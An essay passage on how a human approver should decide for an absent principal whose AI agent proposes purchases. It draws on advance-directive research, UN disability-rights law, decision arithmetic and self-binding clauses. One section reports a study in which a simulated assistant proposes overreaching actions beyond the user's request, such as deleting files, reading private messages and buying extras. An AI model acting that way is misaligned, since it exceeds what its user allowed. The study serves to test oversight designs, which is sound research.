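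An instruction is a choice he made himself, so it avoids the doubts about whether a correct guess respects him. It can also give his daughter authority, which no prediction can. Some critics of AI predictors think medicine should focus on written instructions instead. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* quotes one of them, Mertes, who compares such documents to a "simple hammer" that would do the predictor's job more efficiently. The predictor's proposers reply that people have promoted these documents for decades with limited success, and the evidence mostly supports them.

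### Written instructions and a named person

An advance directive is a document in which a patient prepares for a time when he can't make medical decisions. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* defines its two basic forms for the United States. In a living will, the patient writes instructions, such as refusing a ventilator if he is terminally ill. In a health care power of attorney, he names the surrogate who will decide for him. A combined directive does both.

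A living will records a patient's decisions in advance but doesn't appoint anyone to adapt them when something unexpected happens. A power of attorney does appoint someone, though that person may not know what the patient wants. When the father asks his daughter, "Can you approve things till Sunday?", he gives her something like a power of attorney without telling her how to decide. A $500 limit in the agent's settings is more like a living will, because it applies even when he would have wanted an exception.

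### Five conditions for a living will

*Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) gives five conditions that must all hold for living wills to do what their supporters hope. People must write them, know what treatment they would want, and state it clearly. The document must reach whoever makes the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a living will would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

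In the evidence they collected, several conditions were met much less often than that. About 18 per cent of Americans had a living will. In one study of dialysis patients, everyone thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 per cent had one. Researchers also checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had written a living will, and found that 26 per cent of the charts recorded it accurately and 16 per cent contained the document.

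People who do write instructions may not have settled views. In one study, 201 older people received different descriptions of the same treatment. They accepted it 12 per cent of the time when the description was negative, 18 per cent when it used the wording of an existing directive, and 30 per cent when it was positive. More than three-quarters changed their answer at least once. The father could easily do the same if one form described a ticket as "the cheapest fare" and another described it as "a fare you can't get back".

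Stating the wish clearly is also hard. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, they usually just answered, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." The first living wills were too general to apply to any particular person. Their designers then wrote detailed questionnaires, but these covered more situations than people could think through. Later, patients wrote a "values history" describing their beliefs so that others could work out what they would want, but Fagerlin and Schneider thought the results too bland to be useful. They compare writing a living will to drafting a law, which requires deciding exactly what rule one wants, imagining every case it might apply to, and finding words that cover those cases and no others. Legislatures can't do this either, but courts can interpret what they write.

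Some of these problems are much smaller with an AI agent. Software can show the father's instruction beside every request, so nobody has to search for it. He has also bought plane tickets before, whereas hardly anyone who writes a living will has lived on a ventilator. But he still has to know what he wants and put it into words, and his daughter still has to read it as he meant it.

### Whether the document helps the surrogate

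*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) reports a randomised trial of that last condition, with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly husbands, wives and children. Each surrogate predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. One group of surrogates had no directive. The other four groups read one that the patient had filled in, either about particular medical scenarios or about the patient's values, and in two of those groups the surrogates also discussed it with the patient.

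None of this made the surrogates significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. But where the patient had no earlier directive, a discussion made both people more comfortable and led them to feel that the surrogate understood better. This trial deserves more weight than the study in which surrogates improved after hearing the patient talk about his values, because that study had only 60 pairs and this trial is far larger. It suggests that the father and daughter could have a long conversation about his wishes and both overestimate what she had learned.

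Written instructions did help strangers in a similar study that Fagerlin and Schneider describe. Emergency doctors who had never met the patients predicted their wishes better with a living will than without one, but a living will did not improve predictions by the patients' regular doctors. A shop clerk may therefore gain more from a customer's written instructions than a daughter gains from her father's, because the clerk starts out knowing nothing about the customer.

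The trial is weaker evidence against an instruction that directly answers the question the approver faces. A surrogate who reads about a patient's values still has to work out what they imply about a feeding tube after a stroke, while an approver who reads "Get me to the reunion for under $700" has much less to work out.

### Whether patients get what they asked for

Even if a directive doesn't improve predictions, it could still change a patient's care if doctors follow it. Auriemma, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes*, checked this for 109 seriously ill patients at three American hospitals. They divided each patient's care into periods, starting a new one whenever a doctor or nurse recorded a conversation about the patient's goals. Reviewers who couldn't see those conversations then judged whether the care aimed mainly to prolong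 life, preserve function or keep the patient comfortable.

Care matched the recorded goal in 50 per cent of 398 periods and conflicted with it in 19 per cent. In the other 32 per cent, nobody could tell, because the record contained no conversation or because the goal or the care was unclear. Care matched the goal in 198 of the 272 periods with a clear answer, or 73 per cent, but some of those patients would have received the same care even if nobody had asked them.

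Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, cite two studies with worse results. In one, patients' stated wishes agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2 per cent of the time. In the other, which covered 24 Canadian intensive care units, having a directive made little difference to how much life-sustaining treatment patients over 80 received.

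Doctors rarely seem to ignore a patient's advance directive deliberately. According to research by Joan Teno that Fagerlin and Schneider discuss, the directives were vague, and relatives were often absent or overwhelmed. Doctors also waited to apply them until a patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", by which time they would have stopped treatment anyway. A father who writes to his daughter "only disturb me in an emergency" has the same problem, because she may not recognise the emergency until it is over.

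People also follow instructions more readily when they agree with them. In another study, patients had left instructions about particular treatments, named a surrogate and talked to their doctors. All the doctors were willing to withhold resuscitation, 80 per cent would withhold antibiotics, and only 13 per cent would withhold pain relief. *Dying well with reduced agency*, a review of research on dementia, brain injury and frailty, found that care plans were advisory in practice and were set aside when relatives objected strongly. So although the father wrote his instruction for cases where his daughter thinks he is wrong, those are the cases where she is most likely to disregard it or find a reason why it doesn't quite apply.

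### What defenders of planning say

Defenders of advance care planning reply that these studies mostly test paperwork. *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field* (McMahan, Hickman and Sudore, 2024) describes how the field began with forms and resuscitation orders and has since moved to planning over a person's whole life. Clayton and colleagues argue that planning succeeds when the surrogate understands the patient's values and wishes and commits to carrying them out as best she can, even if she strongly disagrees with them.

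Some recent results favour this broader kind of planning. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* reports a randomised trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Pairs who planned with help from dialysis staff agreed more about the goals of care than pairs who received usual care. Among surrogates whose relative later died, those who had planned were less anxious but no less depressed.

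*Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues, 2024) reports disappointing results from a much larger trial, which covered 64,915 older patients at 51 medical practices. The advance care planning programme led doctors to record the wishes of more patients, but potentially burdensome treatment increased among a subgroup of those who died. Only 4.6 per cent of patients in the practices that offered planning had a guided conversation, so the trial is better evidence about offering such conversations than about having them.

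"Planning" also covers several activities. Prigerson, Viola and colleagues (2023), in *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*, examined signing a do-not-resuscitate order, naming a surrogate and talking to a doctor separately, and found that the results depended on what the patient cared about most. But even supporters of planning accept that written instructions have limits. *A Revised Approach to Advance Personal Planning* repeats a common complaint that such instructions are either too broad or too specific to apply, and Shalowitz and colleagues doubt that any directive could give clear answers for every case. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* points out that people's wishes also change after they sign.

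Fagerlin and Schneider would still consider recommending a living will to patients whose condition is plain, whose crisis is close, and whose wishes are specific and strong. For everyone else, they prefer a power of attorney. It costs little and requires people only to choose someone they trust, and that person will know more when the decision arrives than the patient could have known when signing. The same division would suit an approver. The reunion is much more like the first group's decisions than like a coma twenty years away, because it has a date and a price, and the father probably knows whether he wants to go. He should decide what he can already foresee and leave the rest to his daughter, with some indication of how freely she may act.

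### How much leeway people want to give

Leeway is the freedom a principal gives someone to depart from his stated wishes. Many patients want their surrogates to have leeway. In two large American studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71 and 78 per cent of patients preferred to leave final resuscitation decisions to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed.

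*How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 503 people aged 50 or over in Michigan about joining medical research if they ever developed dementia. Each person said whether they would want to take part, and then how much leeway a close relative should have to choose the opposite for them.

| Imagined study | Some leeway | Complete leeway | No leeway or no answer |
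|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fluid test | 54.5% | 14.5% | 31.0% |
| New drug | 55.1% | 15.5% | 29.4% |
| Vaccine | 52.3% | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Gene transfer by brain surgery | 47.3% | 9.7% | 43.0% |

Kim's team randomly assigned some participants to a day of talks and discussion about the issue. This made them more willing to give leeway for three of the four studies and no less willing for the fourth, so people weren't saying yes just because they hadn't thought about it.

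How much leeway people gave a relative depended heavily on their own original answer. Of those who wanted to join a study, 74 to 81 per cent would let a relative keep them out, but only 36 to 43 per cent of those who didn't want to join would let a relative enrol them. If people feel the same about money, a father who says to buy a plane ticket will forgive a refusal more easily than a father who says not to buy it will forgive a purchase. Nobody has tested this with plane tickets, and being enrolled in brain surgery is more serious than owning an unwanted ticket.

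These results weaken the case for strict obedience, since a surrogate who follows a wish exactly may be giving the patient something he didn't ask for. They don't support ignoring the wish either. At most about one person in seven offered complete leeway, and between three and four in ten offered none or didn't answer. Most chose "some", which is hard to act on. The father would help his daughter more by saying what she may change. For example, he might let her pick a different flight but not decide that he should stay at home.

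### What happened when people wrote rules for an agent

Users can give an AI agent something like a living will by setting rules that allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people. In August 2026, 113 American adults who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some evening planning.

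The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing publicly that the user was travelling, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

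People in one group allowed or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model had already let eight actions through and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule told the agent to act automatically, ask first, or never act. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran without a prompt.

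| Permission design | People | Average requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model decides some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User sets rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the order of the actions and the differences between them, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided case by case, or about 1.4 fewer of the seven actions. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

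The rules protected people so little mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the users, who approved 133. The "allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

That explains why the rules didn't help, but not why people with rules did worse than people without any. Part of the reason may be that people strongly opposed to an action had already chosen "never", so those who saw the request were more relaxed about it. But this can't be the whole reason, because even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, users with rules personally approved 133 of 245 overreaching actions (54 per cent), compared with 40 per cent among users who decided every action themselves. Perhaps people who had just set limits assumed that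 anything reaching them must be within those limits, but Yan's data can't show whether they did.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible, given what people knew. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport, and the "never" rules did block 11 actions that users needed. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing users needed, because both actions in that category went beyond the request, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People could not know in advance what the agent would propose. Not knowing which decisions will arise is also the main difficulty with writing a living will.

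Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. A more serious limit is that the study put nobody's money or messages at risk. People felt equally in control under all three designs, so a father's feeling of being safer after setting his rules isn't evidence that he is safer.

Everyone in the experiment was also approving actions on their own behalf. A participant who approved travel insurance he never asked for may have decided that he wanted it, in which case his approval authorised it. Yan's measure counts that as overreach, although nothing necessarily went wrong. The daughter can't authorise things for her father in this way. If he sets an "ask me first" rule and the software sends the request to her phone, she has to guess his answer. An "ask" rule therefore protects him less than it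 protected Yan's participants, unless the software sends the request to him.

Yan suggests narrower rules, based on the amount, the recipient or the purpose. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule allowing them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness rather than a settled preference. When the approver is a separate person, the approvals are also hers rather than the father's, so the software should put any proposed rule to him.

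### Telling the agent or showing it

Instead of writing rules, the father could let the agent learn from his past purchases. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two methods and gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, because he never thought to rule it out.

In their experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Afterwards they made their own choices in 13 similar pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of these new choices from the person's earlier choices alone, and another predicted 71 per cent from the written instructions alone. The difference is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a choice out of 13.

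An agent given just two of a person's earlier choices predicted as well as one given a whole set of written instructions. The problem was how people wrote their instructions, since instructions that an AI model wrote for the same task did about as well as the full list of choices. Choices worked better for about half of the participants and instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. When people had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

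Lotteries are simpler than travel, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. The father's past trips will be a rougher guide to a reunion he attends once a decade. Still, he would be wise to leave his daughter examples as well as rules. If he writes that he doesn't mind layovers, but he has paid extra for a direct flight on each of his last ten trips, the trips are probably the better guide to what he prefers.

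But past choices can't set a limit. The fact that a man has often spent $600 on flights doesn't give anyone permission to spend $600 of his money this week. He may have a new reason to spend less that doesn't appear in any record, such as a roof that needs replacing.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment systems can now enforce some of these limits. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a record of what a user has authorised, signed with a cryptographic key so that any later change can be detected. A user who is present signs for a specific basket and price. One who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as what to buy, the highest price and a deadline, and the agent may complete a purchase that meets them.

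A mandate avoids two of the living will's failures, because it is available when the purchase happens and a shop or bank can check the purchase against it. But it doesn't make it easier for the father to know what he wants or to say it. If he signs for "the cheapest fare under $500", the mandate will authorise the flight with the extremely long layover.

A signed limit can also be too rigid. Suppose he calls his daughter to say that $600 is fine. The signed limit is still $500, so he has to sign again, which may be awkward from a campsite. If she signs for him on his phone, the record will show his key, not that she made the decision. It would be better to give her her own key, with a limit he sets, so that he can see afterwards which purchases she approved.

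### A note the father could leave

A mandate can hold the firm limits, but the daughter also needs to know what they are for. The father might leave her this note:

> I'm away until Sunday evening. The agent is there to pay my usual bills, keep the house running and get me to the reunion. I do want to go, whatever I say about it. Don't approve a fare over $500 without asking me, counting the whole return journey with bags and fees. Don't approve payments to anyone I haven't paid before, or any permanent deletions. Please don't make exceptions because you're fairly sure I'd agree. If the house is flooding, forget the limits and call a plumber. Inside the limits, you choose. I'd pay $50 more to fly direct. If you can't decide whether a flight is good enough, book it, because missing the reunion would bother me more than wasting the fare. Text me about anything over a limit. If I haven't answered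 when the offer runs out, let it go. I'll sort it out on Sunday and I won't blame you.

The first paragraph gives his purposes, which she will need when the agent proposes something he didn't foresee. It also states whether he wants to go, which was the question she was least able to answer. The limits come next, with the one exception he can easily imagine. He keeps them few because his daughter would probably stop reading a list of thirty rules on her phone.

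In the third paragraph, he gives her leeway over details and says which mistake he minds more. She could hardly have worked that out herself, so this single sentence helps her more than a careful estimate of his character would. Because he minds missing the reunion more than wasting the fare, the break-even threshold for approving falls below one-half.

In the last paragraph, he tells her when to contact him and what to do if he doesn't reply, so she won't have to guess again if a text goes unanswered. He also says he won't blame her, which removes one reason for an approver to be too cautious.

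### Where the $500 rule works and where it fails

The instruction "No fare over $500 without asking me" works well for the $600 ticket. The daughter texts him and he says yes or no, so she doesn't have to judge whether reunions are worthwhile or how sure she is that he would go. If he doesn't answer, she lets the fare expire. He may then pay $300 more on Sunday, but he accepted that risk when he wrote the note.

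A $500 limit fails if the approver reads it as permission for everything below $500. Suppose the agent finds a $490 fare that requires a night on an airport bench. The limit doesn't address this, and an agent that searches for anything under a limit is quite likely to find such fares. The approver has to consider the purpose of the trip and the traveler's preference for direct flights, so she should refuse the fare and ask the agent for a better one.

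The wording causes trouble too. If he had written only the first sentence, the agent could have proposed two single tickets at $300 each, or a $480 fare with $70 for a suitcase, without clearly breaking the rule. He prevents this by counting the whole return journey. But the rule still covers only fares, so it allows a non-refundable hotel room at $450. If he changes "fare" to "trip" to include the hotel, almost every trip will exceed $500 and she will have to text him about it. Fagerlin and Schneider found the same problem with living wills, where each improvement to the document in one respect made it worse in another.

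A price limit can also become outdated. If he set it when the usual fare was $400 and every airline now charges $520, a limit meant to catch unusual purchases will block every ordinary one. The daughter shouldn't quietly raise it to $600, even if she is sure he would agree, because he has asked her not to. She can tell him the limit no longer makes sense and let him choose a new one.

The surrogates in Ditto's trial felt that they understood the patient better after talking, but they predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately. Before the father leaves, he and the approver could test the note on ten of last month's purchases. She would decide each one from the note alone, and he would then say what he had wanted. Comparing their answers would at least show him which sentences she had misread, while he could still rewrite them.

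## When to ask the principal, and what to do when wishes change

The father's note covers flights, floods and payments to strangers. On Wednesday, the agent proposes selling his old canoe to a neighbour who has offered $350, and the note doesn't mention canoes. His daughter could go back to guessing or ring him. The argument for ringing is that an approver should help the principal make his own decision wherever possible, and decide for him only when nothing else works.

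Hardly anyone disputes that an approver should ask the principal when he is on a campsite with a phone. Asking becomes controversial when the principal has dementia, psychosis or an intellectual disability, because helping him decide may take an hour, and his answer may still be unclear or plainly bad for him.

### Helping someone decide

In supported decision-making, one person helps another to understand a decision, form a view and express it, but the person being helped still makes the decision. Suppose a woman in the middle stages of dementia wants to visit her sister, and her agent has found six trains. Her son, who approves the agent's bookings, could choose a train for her. To help her decide instead, he could turn off the television, show her a photograph of her sister, narrow the six trains to two, and ask whether she would like to arrive before or after lunch.

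*Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* (De Sabbata, 2020) cites studies that support each of these steps. Too many options overwhelm people with dementia, and noise makes it hard for them to take in information. Some people who seemed to have no view could explain their wishes once they were in a quieter place or heard a simpler question. In a Norwegian pilot study, helpers at first only explained the decision. As the illness advanced, they decided together with the person, and eventually they decided for the person, using what they had learned earlier. So a son who helps his mother choose trains now will also know more about her preferences when she can no longer choose.

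Cutting six trains to two already influences her choice. De Sabbata accepts that nobody can simplify a decision neutrally, and suggests involving several people with different interests, such as a relative, a doctor and an independent advocate, who can stop one another from pressuring the person deciding. Booking a train doesn't require an advocate, but if the agent proposes paying the son for his mother's care, someone other than the son should help her decide.

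### What the UN convention requires

The legal case for this approach rests on Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a treaty adopted in 2006. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity, which is distinct from mental capacity, is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions the law recognises, such as signing a contract. States must give people access to the support they may need to use their legal capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

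The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, concluded from this in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity. It says states must therefore abolish guardianship and other substitute decision-making, and that offering support alongside them isn't enough. It also rejects the best-interests standard for adults. If people have made significant efforts and still can't establish what an adult wants, they must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The convention keeps best interests as a primary consideration for children with disabilities, so the Committee's rejection doesn't extend to a parent approving a young child's purchases.

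The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities originally defined substitute decision-making by three features: a person loses legal capacity, others can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and the decision-maker goes by the person's objective best interests. In 2018, the Committee changed the "and" to "or", so any one feature is now enough. The definition is a useful test of the father's arrangement with his daughter, although he isn't disabled and the convention doesn't govern it. He has kept his legal capacity and chose his daughter himself, but if she refuses the fare because the trip would be objectively bad for him, she meets the third feature and is deciding in the way the Committee wants to abolish.

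A "best interpretation" sounds a lot like substituted judgment, and an interpreter would use much of the same evidence, including past statements and behaviour. The main difference is that someone using substituted judgment starts by imagining the person with full capacity, while an interpreter starts with what the person is expressing now, however unclearly. Skowron, of York Law School, points out that the Committee gave little guidance on the new standard and warns against treating the "best" interpretation as simply the true one. Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments*, cites a more practical suggestion, that supporters should be able to give a reasonable account of how they reached their interpretation. The son could do this by explaining that his mother smiled at the mention of lunch with her sister and frowned at the later train, but not by saying only that he thought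 it was for the best.

### Objections from psychiatrists and governments

Many psychiatrists think this reading would hurt the people it should protect. Appelbaum (2016), in *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, argues that families could no longer manage the money of a relative with dementia, or stop someone in a manic episode from spending their life savings. He adds that doctors would have to respect a delirious patient's refusal of treatment for pneumonia. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) has asked the Committee to reconsider.

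In *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, Finnerty and Laing (2022) collect other objections from lawyers and philosophers. The Essex Autonomy Project, a British research group, argues that the convention does not explicitly require an end to substitute decisions. It also points out that states must respect people's rights as well as their will and preferences, and these can conflict when a preference endangers someone's life. Scholten and Gather worry about undue influence, because a helper can steer a decision while appearing only to assist.

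Governments have mostly kept their existing systems. According to Appelbaum, some ratified the convention with reservations about legal capacity, while others declared they already complied when they plainly didn't. *Is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Impacting Mental Health Laws and Policies in High-Income Countries?* reports that Australia recorded its own interpretation of Article 12 and that the Committee responded with concern. Ireland went further than most towards the Committee's view. Its 2015 act uses will and preferences, but also requires that any intervention benefit the person. The Committee hasn't softened its position. A collection of its recommendations from the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes one that North Korea abolish all forms of substitute decision-making.

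The Committee's defenders reply that the old system relies on mental capacity tests that don't work very well. De Sabbata cites experiments in which doctors often disagreed about whether people in the early and middle stages of dementia had capacity. Usually only people with a diagnosis have to pass such a test, while everyone else may decide on impulse. Flynn adds that people tend to invent persuasive reasons when asked to justify a choice, so a capacity test may partly measure how well they argue. On De Sabbata's reading, the Committee's model lets helpers correct mistakes of fact, suggest waiting for a clearer moment, and sometimes say no, rather than requiring them to accept whatever a person says first.

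De Sabbata describes a man with schizophrenia and life-threatening pneumonia who refused both antipsychotics and antibiotics but said he wanted to stay alive. His carers and guardian first tried to persuade him. They then respected his refusal of antipsychotics but gave him the minimum antibiotics needed to remove the danger of death.

That seems the right outcome, but it is hard to distinguish from substitute decision-making. The man had refused the antibiotics, and other people gave them to him anyway. Under the Committee's standard, they did have to justify this by something he wanted, which protects people from a carer's own tastes. The standard helps much less with someone who is manic and sincerely wants everything he is buying. Anyone who sets his wishes aside as "not really him" is making something like a judgment of capacity.

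An approver can follow the Committee's sequence without settling this dispute, by helping the person decide before she interprets anything. She can also hold a manic relative's $30,000 order for a few days, as with the $40,000 transfer.

### When a question is worth the trouble

The father can decide perfectly well by himself, so the only argument against asking him is that it costs him something. He has to stop what he is doing, read the message and think about it, and the fare may rise in the meantime. Under the approval rule, approving costs him (1 − *p*) × *L* on average and refusing costs him *p* × *G*, where *p* is the chance that he wants the action, and *L* and *G* are his losses from a wrong approval and a wrong refusal. Let *c* be the cost of asking, counting both trouble and delay. If he answers in time and knows his own mind, *c* is all he loses, so his daughter should ask when

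*c* < the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *L* and *p* × *G*

She should ask him when her better guess would cost him more on average than the question would. If there is an 80 per cent chance that he wants the $600 fare, approving it has an average cost of 0.2 × $600 = $120, and refusing it has an average cost of 0.8 × $300 = $240. Approving is therefore her better guess. If the trouble of answering a question costs him the equivalent of $20, asking saves him $100 on average, so she should ask.

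| Chance that he wants to go | Average loss from approving | Average loss from refusing | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $570 | $15 | $15 |
| 30% | $420 | $90 | $90 |
| Two-thirds | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 80% | $120 | $240 | $120 |
| 97% | $18 | $291 | $18 |

Asking is worth most at the approval threshold, where she can't tell which guess is better. Its value there is at most *L* × *G* / (*L* + *G*), or $200 for the fare. If asking costs $20, she should ask unless the chance that he wants to go is below about 7 per cent or above about 97 per cent.

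Asking is often not worth the cost for small purchases. For the $12 subscription that would cost $36 to restart, asking has an expected saving of at most $9, so a $20 question is never worth it, however unsure she is. Even a $5 question costs too much if she is 80 per cent sure he would renew, because the expected loss from approving without asking is only $2.40. But for a dozen such renewals, the expected loss is $28.80. She could list all twelve in one message, and his answer might settle next year's renewals as well.

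Delay can also make asking too expensive. Suppose he will answer by tomorrow morning, but the fare may rise by $300 overnight. The rise hurts him only if he wants to go, so its expected cost is $240 times the chance of the rise. If that chance is 30 per cent, waiting costs $72 and asking costs $20. The total of $92 is less than the $120 she risks by approving now. At 50 per cent, the total is $140, so she should approve the fare tonight.

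A reversible step may be better than both. If the airline will hold the seat until Sunday for $15 and she has the authority to pay for the hold, she should do so and let him decide at home. If she can't reach him at all, a hold is worth up to $120. She does need to make sure somebody remembers to use or release the seat, just as somebody has to remember to cancel a free trial.

Medda and Gong use a similar distinction in their dementia-care design, which lets the agent take reversible steps authorised in advance. If no action is permitted, the agent refuses, asks for clarification or passes the case to someone. The planner counts extra work for carers against an action, but only when comparing actions that consent and authority already allow. The daughter's arithmetic likewise applies only to options her father's note allows, so she must still ask him about a $510 fare, even if she is 99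 per cent sure of his answer.

The $20 figure is invented, and an approver can easily misjudge it. If she mainly fears blame, she will ask too often, because the principal is the one interrupted, and after the tenth message he may start tapping yes without reading. It would be simpler for him to tell her that one text a day is fine. Each text should give the price, the refund terms, the deadline and what she will do if he doesn't reply. A leading question like "You don't really want to sit through that again, do you?" isn't the deception or manipulation that the Committee counts as undue influence, but it could still get her the answer she prefers.

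### How long an answer lasts

The principal's answer may change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Auriemma and co-authors indicating that only about 70 per cent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care are stable over time. Relatives predict patients' choices correctly about 68 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different studies and measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but a patient's old answer may sometimes be no better a guide to his present wishes than a relative's guess.

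*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* treats an instruction as more than evidence of what someone wants. It follows the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who regard an advance directive as an act of will, much like giving consent. This is why the father's $500 limit stands until he changes it, even if his daughter has better evidence of what he wants. Changed wishes are awkward for the same reason, since the same person can perform two acts of will that conflict.

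No comparable figure exists for plane tickets or groceries. People probably change their minds about holidays more often than about life support, with less at stake each time. The father could allow for this by setting an end date for his instructions.

### The earlier self and the present one

Suppose a woman has been a vegetarian for fifty years because she thinks killing animals is wrong. When doctors diagnose her with dementia, she tells her grocery agent never to order meat and asks her son to approve any changes. Four years later, she tries bacon at a neighbour's house, loves it, and asks the agent for some. The agent sends the request to her son.

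Ronald Dworkin's argument favours refusing, provided she has lost the capacity for autonomy, by which he meant the ability to act from her own character and convictions. Her pleasure in bacon is an experiential interest, while her concern for animals is a critical one, and critical interests don't depend on how anything feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cared about his wooden boat, which it makes sense to preserve for his sake even after he dies. In Dworkin's view, the interests someone defined for herself while autonomous remain her most important ones, even if she can no longer understand them.

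Rebecca Dresser argued for following the current wishes of the woman at the breakfast table, because the woman's son can only affect her life from now on. It may be sad that her old principle goes unfulfilled, but refusing her the bacon does nothing for the woman she was four years ago, and it disappoints her today. The example of the sailor's boat is a reasonable reply, since people do honour the wishes of the dead. Dresser also suggested that dementia can change someone's psychology so much that the result is a numerically different person, whom the earlier one has no right to govern. But if the son's mother had been replaced by someone new, it would be unclear why the new person should have her house and savings, or why he should approve that person's groceries.

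Jeff McMahan raised a similar doubt without claiming that one person replaces another. He thought people's special concern for their own future should weaken as their psychological ties to it weaken. But he still sided with the earlier self when the later one had lost the capacities of a person and had only slight interests at stake.

Agnieszka Jaworska agreed that capacity matters but thought Dworkin chose the wrong capacity. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family or about helping others, yet be too confused to do much for them. Jaworska held that such a person's present interests keep their authority as long as she can value things, and that other people should help her act on her values.

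So the son should find out what his mother still values. If she still weeps when a lamb dies on television and hasn't connected bacon with pigs, ordering it would go against a value she still holds, and he should explain or offer her something else. If he tells her plainly what bacon is, and she no longer minds but still cares about breakfasts with her neighbour, he should order it. Seana Shiffrin requires even less of the mother. She holds that anyone who can make choices and control her experience through them has a claim to do so, which means the request itself gives the son a reason to agree.

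Jaworska's view is the most useful to an approver because it depends on things the approver can observe and discuss with the principal. Dworkin's is more persuasive when the conviction shaped a whole life and the new pleasure is slight and easy to replace. In unpublished work, Jaworska also compares how vital each interest is, and argues that a present interest in staying alive can outweigh an earlier wish to avoid life with dementia. Neither eating bacon nor avoiding it is nearly that important. If the mother enjoys vegetarian rashers just as much, her son can respect both her earlier conviction and her present pleasure.

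### Instructions meant to bind a later self

Some people want an earlier instruction to override their later wishes. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him when he begs for release. Writers on advance directives call such an instruction a Ulysses clause. A man with bipolar disorder might tell his sister, "If I've slept less than four hours for three nights running, refuse anything over $200, whatever I say."

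Scholten and Gather object that advance directives make little sense under the Committee's reading, because they take effect when someone loses capacity, a threshold the Committee no longer recognises. Flynn answers that the person can choose another trigger, such as particular behaviour, admission to hospital, or agreement among several named supporters that he is in crisis. She would also allow Ulysses clauses, though she expects few people to want them.

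Flynn defends people's present wishes but accepts a clause designed to override them, on the grounds that disabled people should have this option on an equal basis with others. Equality doesn't clearly support the clause, though, because a capable patient who refused surgery last month may accept it today, and no doctor would hold him to his refusal. A better justification is that whoever wrote the clause knows from experience what these episodes do to them, and chose both the trigger and the person who applies it.

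A built-in delay removes much of the difficulty. He could write that he may cancel the rule at any time with 72 hours' notice. This protects most of his savings if he is manic, though if he has really changed his mind, he loses three days and perhaps a bargain. The rule should take effect on a sign his sister can check, such as hours of sleep. If it said "when I'm not myself", she would have to decide when that was, and she might apply it to any purchase she disliked.

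The software also has to support self-binding rules. Medda and Gong's system rejects instructions that newer ones have replaced. That is a sensible default, but a simple version would treat "ignore the limit", sent at two in the morning, as the latest instruction. A developer who offers self-binding rules needs to store each rule with the conditions for changing it.

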